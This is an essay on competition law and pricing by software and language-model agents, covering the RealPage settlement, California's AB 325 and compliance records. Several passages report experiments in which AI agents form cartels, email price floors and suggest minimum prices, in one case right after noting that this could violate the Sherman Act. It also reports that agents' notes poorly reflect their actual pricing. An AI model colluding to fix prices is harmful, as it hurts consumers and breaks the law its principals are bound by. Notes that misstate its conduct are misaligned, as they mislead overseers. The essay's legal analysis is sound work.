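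The largest dispute of this kind, over apartment rents, ended in settlements. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) accuses RealPage and its landlords of two unlawful agreements, one to share confidential data and another to use software they knew would align their prices. The second accusation goes further than the hotel rulings, but the settlement left it undecided.

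Under the settlement, RealPage's software must base each recommendation on the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on other confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It must not make recommendations hard to reject, and an outside monitor will check its compliance for three years. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing (The Real Deal, *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit*, 2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

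A court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million for renters with RealPage and landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), note that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who was right.

None of these cases concerns a language-model agent. RealPage's models, for example, predict whether a tenant will renew a lease. The restrictions on RealPage's data would hardly affect two GPT-4 sellers, which set their prices using only their own results and each other's public prices.

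If a vendor ran one language-model agent for several rivals but kept each client's data separate, it would resemble Cendyn as the Las Vegas plaintiffs described it. Tian's experiment is closer to the Atlantic City complaint, because one program read both sellers' records and wrote the advice both followed. If firms knowingly signed up to such a service, a claimant would have much of the evidence it needs. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to someone else, and an agent that sets prices itself also raises that question.

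In Europe, a firm can be liable for staying silent about a vendor's plan. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message that it was capping their online discounts at 3 per cent. The Court of Justice held that if agencies knew of the message, a court could presume they had taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. If a vendor sent such a message today, a firm's AI agent might be the only one to read it, and a court would have to decide whether the firm then knew.

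### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids firms from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* explains that the term covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data, public or not, to recommend or influence prices. Read literally, this definition could include a language model that two shops both use with each other's prices in the prompt, though the ban would apply only if the shops had also agreed to restrain trade.

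The law also forbids pressuring others to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. It makes complaints harder to dismiss early, because claimants no longer have to rule out independent conduct. According to SCOCAblog, Cendyn's software falls outside the definition because it used no competitor data. But the Las Vegas complaint described a tool that fed competitors' public prices into the software, so the lack of an agreement looks like the bigger obstacle.

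In Mondaq's *Regulators Consider A New Theory On Algorithmic Coordination (Podcast)*, the interviewer says Seattle and San Francisco have banned algorithmic pricing tools for housing. His guest, the lawyer Arman Oruc, adds that New York passed a similar law, which opponents then challenged.

### Does it matter that the agent copied?

Where an agent got the idea to collude hardly matters for liability. A sales manager who joins a cartel because his last employer ran one is as liable as one who worked out the profits on paper. If an agent's act counts as its owner's act, an emailed price floor is illegal whether the agent took the idea from its training text or calculated that it would be profitable.

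Copying could still be misleading evidence, however, because one of the plus factors is conduct against a firm's own interest. In Atlantic City, the plaintiffs pointed out that hotel rates rose even as occupancy fell. An agent that keeps its price high because it expects rivals to punish a cut is acting in its own interest, but one that matches a rival's price rise out of imitation, when the rival would never punish a cut, gives up profit in a way that looks like a sacrifice made for a cartel.

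A court could therefore be more suspicious of an agent that merely copied collusion than of one that colluded strategically. The Gemini sellers whose prices got stuck at 3.00 in Lee's market might look the most suspicious. An expert witness could help by rerunning the agents with forced price cuts.

The origin of the conduct may also affect what a firm should have foreseen. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, in *Agentic AI*, expect regulators to ask whether a business could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its agent did. A firm cannot inspect a commercial model's training text, but researchers have published many experiments in which such models overcharge or form cartels. A firm that never tested its agent would therefore have trouble claiming that it could not have foreseen such conduct.

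### Too little law or too much

Prompers and colleagues conclude that a company cannot avoid liability just because an algorithm made the decision. This seems right, and it would cover most of the cartels in the vending-machine simulation. But it only makes the firm responsible for what its agent does. Conduct that would be lawful for a human manager remains lawful for an agent, so firms would still not be liable when their agents only watch each other's prices.

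SCOCAblog argues that competition law has a gap because software can now produce the results of a cartel through decisions that the law treats as independent. It considers making firms liable if they knew, or should have known, that their algorithm facilitates collusion, but notes that this might encourage them not to find out. It suggests that waiting may be the most realistic course.

The experiments show that the gap is real, since Q-learners learned to punish price cuts without communicating. It is less clear how much the gap matters for current language models. In Tran and Yu's market, GPT-5.2 matched price cuts but seldom reached cartel-like prices. A rule based on awareness would also need a way to tell collusion from clumsy overpricing.

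Others worry that existing law may reach too far. One is a Mint columnist who warned nine years ago that the law could not deal with colluding algorithms. Oruc, who represented a defendant in *Gibson*, argues that good software naturally attracts competing firms, and that choosing a useful product should not get them into antitrust trouble. The Ninth Circuit had a similar concern. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that several hotels hire, and saw no reason to make some of them hire a worse one.

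This is a good argument against the original version of AB 325, which would have covered any pricing algorithm used by several firms in a market, even if they shared no data. Because a few companies supply most of the leading language models, that version could have applied to many ordinary shops. The argument is weaker against a ban on using rivals' confidential data, because a vendor can leave those data out, as RealPage has agreed to do.

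### Regulating a prompt

Competition lawyers often tell employees not to write about crushing or dominating rivals, because it looks bad in court. Giving the same advice to people who write prompts could backfire. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Gemini agents decide how much of each of two products to produce. Agents with a prompt about dominating the market took five rounds to divide the products partially between them, while agents with a prompt about efficiency divided them completely in two rounds.

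Each prompt ran for only ten rounds, so this result could easily be due to chance. But in Fish and colleagues' much larger experiment, the prompt that permitted aggressive options also led to lower prices than the blander one. A compliance department that removed aggressive language from a prompt might therefore raise prices without knowing it.

A regulator could hardly ban the blander prompt either, because it tells the model to seek long-run profit, and the Ninth Circuit saw nothing anticompetitive in a firm maximising its profit. A regulator also couldn't rely on an approved wording, since even a written ban on collusion worked in one experiment but not in another. An approval would effectively cover only one prompt, used with one version of one model in one kind of market.

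Jain and Kiran propose that firms disclose their prompts and test different wordings in simulations before using an agent. Testing is more promising because it measures what the agent charges, and it could draw on the technical audits that economists have proposed. Public disclosure could make tacit collusion easier, because a seller that reads its rival's prompt learns how the rival's agent is likely to respond to a price cut. Firms should therefore disclose prompts to the regulator in confidence.

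Jain and Kiran also want guidance on when similar prompts create a risk of liability. Similar prompts are weak evidence of an agreement by themselves, since many firms will independently ask for maximum profit, but an email in which two firms settle on the wording would be strong evidence.

### What records to keep

Lawyers already advise firms to document their independent pricing decisions. Martino, Weiss and colleagues, in *United States: Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case*, also recommend mapping where pricing data come from and recording legitimate reasons for using the software. A firm with a language-model agent would need more than this, because the agent also reads its own notes, which can change its prices. To show how it had instructed its agent, a firm would need to keep:

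- every version of the prompt, with its dates, who approved it and why they changed it
- the model's name, version and settings, since an update can change its behaviour while the prompt stays the same
- the market data the agent received, and whether each item was public
- the notes the agent wrote for itself
- all messages to and from other firms, their agents and any shared vendor
- the prices it set, and any that staff overrode
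- the results of tests with other wordings, including the ones the firm rejected.

The tests would probably be the most useful, because they can show that the firm looked for collusion and what it did when it found it. The agent's explanations are a weaker defence, since models' notes have been a poor guide to their pricing.

Those notes could still do a firm a lot of harm. Shortly before suggesting minimum prices, Opus 5 wrote that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, and a note like that in a real company's files would be very useful to a claimant. A firm that kept no notes to avoid this risk would have little evidence that its agent had set a high price independently.
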